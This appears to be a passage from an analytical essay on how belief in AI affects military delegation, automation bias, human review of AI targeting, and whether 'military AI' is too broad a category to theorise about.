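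These explanations could all hold at once, but they conflict when leaders believe in a technology that their organizations cannot absorb. In that case, the wonder-weapon account predicts heavy spending and hasty delegation, while Horowitz's theory predicts little change in the units. The rapid spread of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, supports Horowitz's theory because the platform was cheap and disrupted nobody's career. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will be a harder test because it takes people and money from the existing services.

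Automatic drone guidance in Ukraine is the clearest case of delegation to AI so far, but the rival theories can also explain it. The software was cheap, its task was narrow, and skilled troops were adapting to jamming. Grossman and Goldman note that more expensive weapons had used similar image-tracking since the 1970s. The case is therefore not evidence that belief in a war-winning weapon caused the delegation.

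Lindsay's theory may be right, but it is hard to refute because it allows almost any result. He concludes that AI's effect on national security is "profoundly indeterminant," because AI can change the power to win, the losses from fighting, a state's demands and its uncertainty all at once. One of his narrower arguments is easier to check. He argues that a government that fights with robots may seem unwilling to risk its own soldiers, so its enemies may doubt its resolve and attack civilians instead. He cites research finding that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks against civilians. If he is right, winning battles without risking soldiers could make a government's threats less persuasive.

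### How AI differs from earlier weapons

The V-2 had one use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines such technologies by their wide range of uses, their room for continual improvement and their need for other technologies to change along with them. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe expect military AI to have similarly broad and delayed effects, so an early disappointment would be weak evidence about the long run.

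They also dispute the prediction that rivals catch up. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to follow up on that early success. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI is more like electricity than like MIRVs, a rival may copy a particular tool quickly and still fall behind across its armed forces. This would favor countries with strong AI industries, including both China and the United States.

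Private companies developed most of this AI technology, whereas governments sponsored the V-2 and the atomic bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns that some vendors have marketed language models as able to replace intelligence analysts immediately. Auditors of the Gulf War also found exaggerated sales claims. But a government without its own experts has to rely on the seller to explain what the product can do, so the paper recommends that the Pentagon build an independent team to test such claims.

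Developers can also update software far faster than engineers can redesign a rocket. This should let armies correct mistakes sooner, although Lin points out that security rules, certification and operational testing still slow updates. It also makes bad news easier for advocates to dismiss, because they can say that an estimate applies to last month's model and that the next version will fix the problem.

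Frequent updates could also help a leader stay ahead. In 2003, Google introduced a new system for analyzing very large amounts of data. By the time its competitors had an open-source equivalent, Google had moved on to the next generation. Grossman and Goldman also give a counterexample, in which smaller specialized models found some of the same software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered in spring 2026. A search may be easier, though, once people know there is something to find.

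### Does belief in AI bring delegation with it?

Hitler could believe the V-2 would win the war without giving up any decision. But someone who believes AI will win wars by deciding faster than people can has already accepted, in principle, that AI should make the decisions.

Even a modest overestimate of such a system makes human review look less useful. The number of mistakes that a reviewer prevents is roughly:

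errors caught = targets × the machine's error rate × share of errors the reviewer notices

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 targets and notices half the errors. A commander who took the missile-spotting program's 90 percent confidence at face value would expect 100 errors, with the reviewer catching 50. At the accuracy the program showed in the test, there would be 750 errors, and the reviewer would catch 375. Germany built too many V-2 rockets because it overestimated them, but overestimating a targeting program can also persuade a commander that nobody needs to check its work.

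Government actions in 2026 fit this argument only partly. Pentagon leaders expected a decisive advantage from AI but still promised that people would make the final decisions. Israeli intelligence officers' account of Lavender, which the army disputes, is better evidence, because they described very brief reviews of the output of a system that the army had found mostly accurate. Many of the people it marked were not about to attack, so confidence in the software may explain the brief reviews better than a lack of time does. Pressure to produce targets could also explain them.

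Even if the officers were right, they were describing trust in the software's accuracy, not a belief that it would win the war. An officer could trust a program completely and still think it would make little difference to the outcome, while a minister who expected AI to decide the next war might insist on approving every strike. Delegation to AI is therefore more closely tied to confidence in a machine's reliability than to belief in a decisive weapon.

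Armed forces could test whether belief or necessity leads units to hand decisions to AI by comparing units that have the same time limits and equally good communications but differ in their confidence in the software. If the more confident units checked fewer of its proposals, belief would have an effect of its own. If only units with jammed communications or little time handed over decisions, necessity would be the better explanation.

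### Is "AI" too broad a category?

Much military AI has nothing to do with choosing targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that nobody should praise, criticize or regulate "military AI" as a single thing. They describe systems that process intelligence, recommend targets, steer weapons, coordinate swarms, manage supplies, develop tactics and handle paperwork. An objection to one system often does not apply to another. For example, automation bias is a serious danger when an officer approves a strike, but it matters much less when it leads a mechanic to replace an aircraft part too early.

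The argument is convincing, so the predictions should be narrower. Software that steers a drone through jamming will probably keep taking over the last seconds of a flight, unless fiber-optic cables or better radios restore the link. Where commanders reward staff for producing many targets, the time spent on each target will probably fall. Logistics programs are more likely to fail because of poor data or because units never fit them into their daily work, two of the common causes of failure that Grossman and Goldman list.

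Even a single model may be hard to generalize about, because its behavior can change with its instructions. The Council on Foreign Relations' contributors report that telling a language model to "be cautious" or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced its aggressive choices in simulated crises. They therefore think that warnings based on unmodified models are exaggerated. That is a fair criticism of experiments that use only one set of instructions, but the same result suggests that a model could choose more aggressively if a hurried staff officer left out a few words.

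Treating AI as a single category is less of a problem when predicting what leaders will do, because leaders treat it that way themselves. Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" without limiting the order to a particular kind of system. When officials set budgets and rules for AI as a whole, the success of maintenance software can make them more confident in software that selects targets, even though it is no evidence that the targeting software works.
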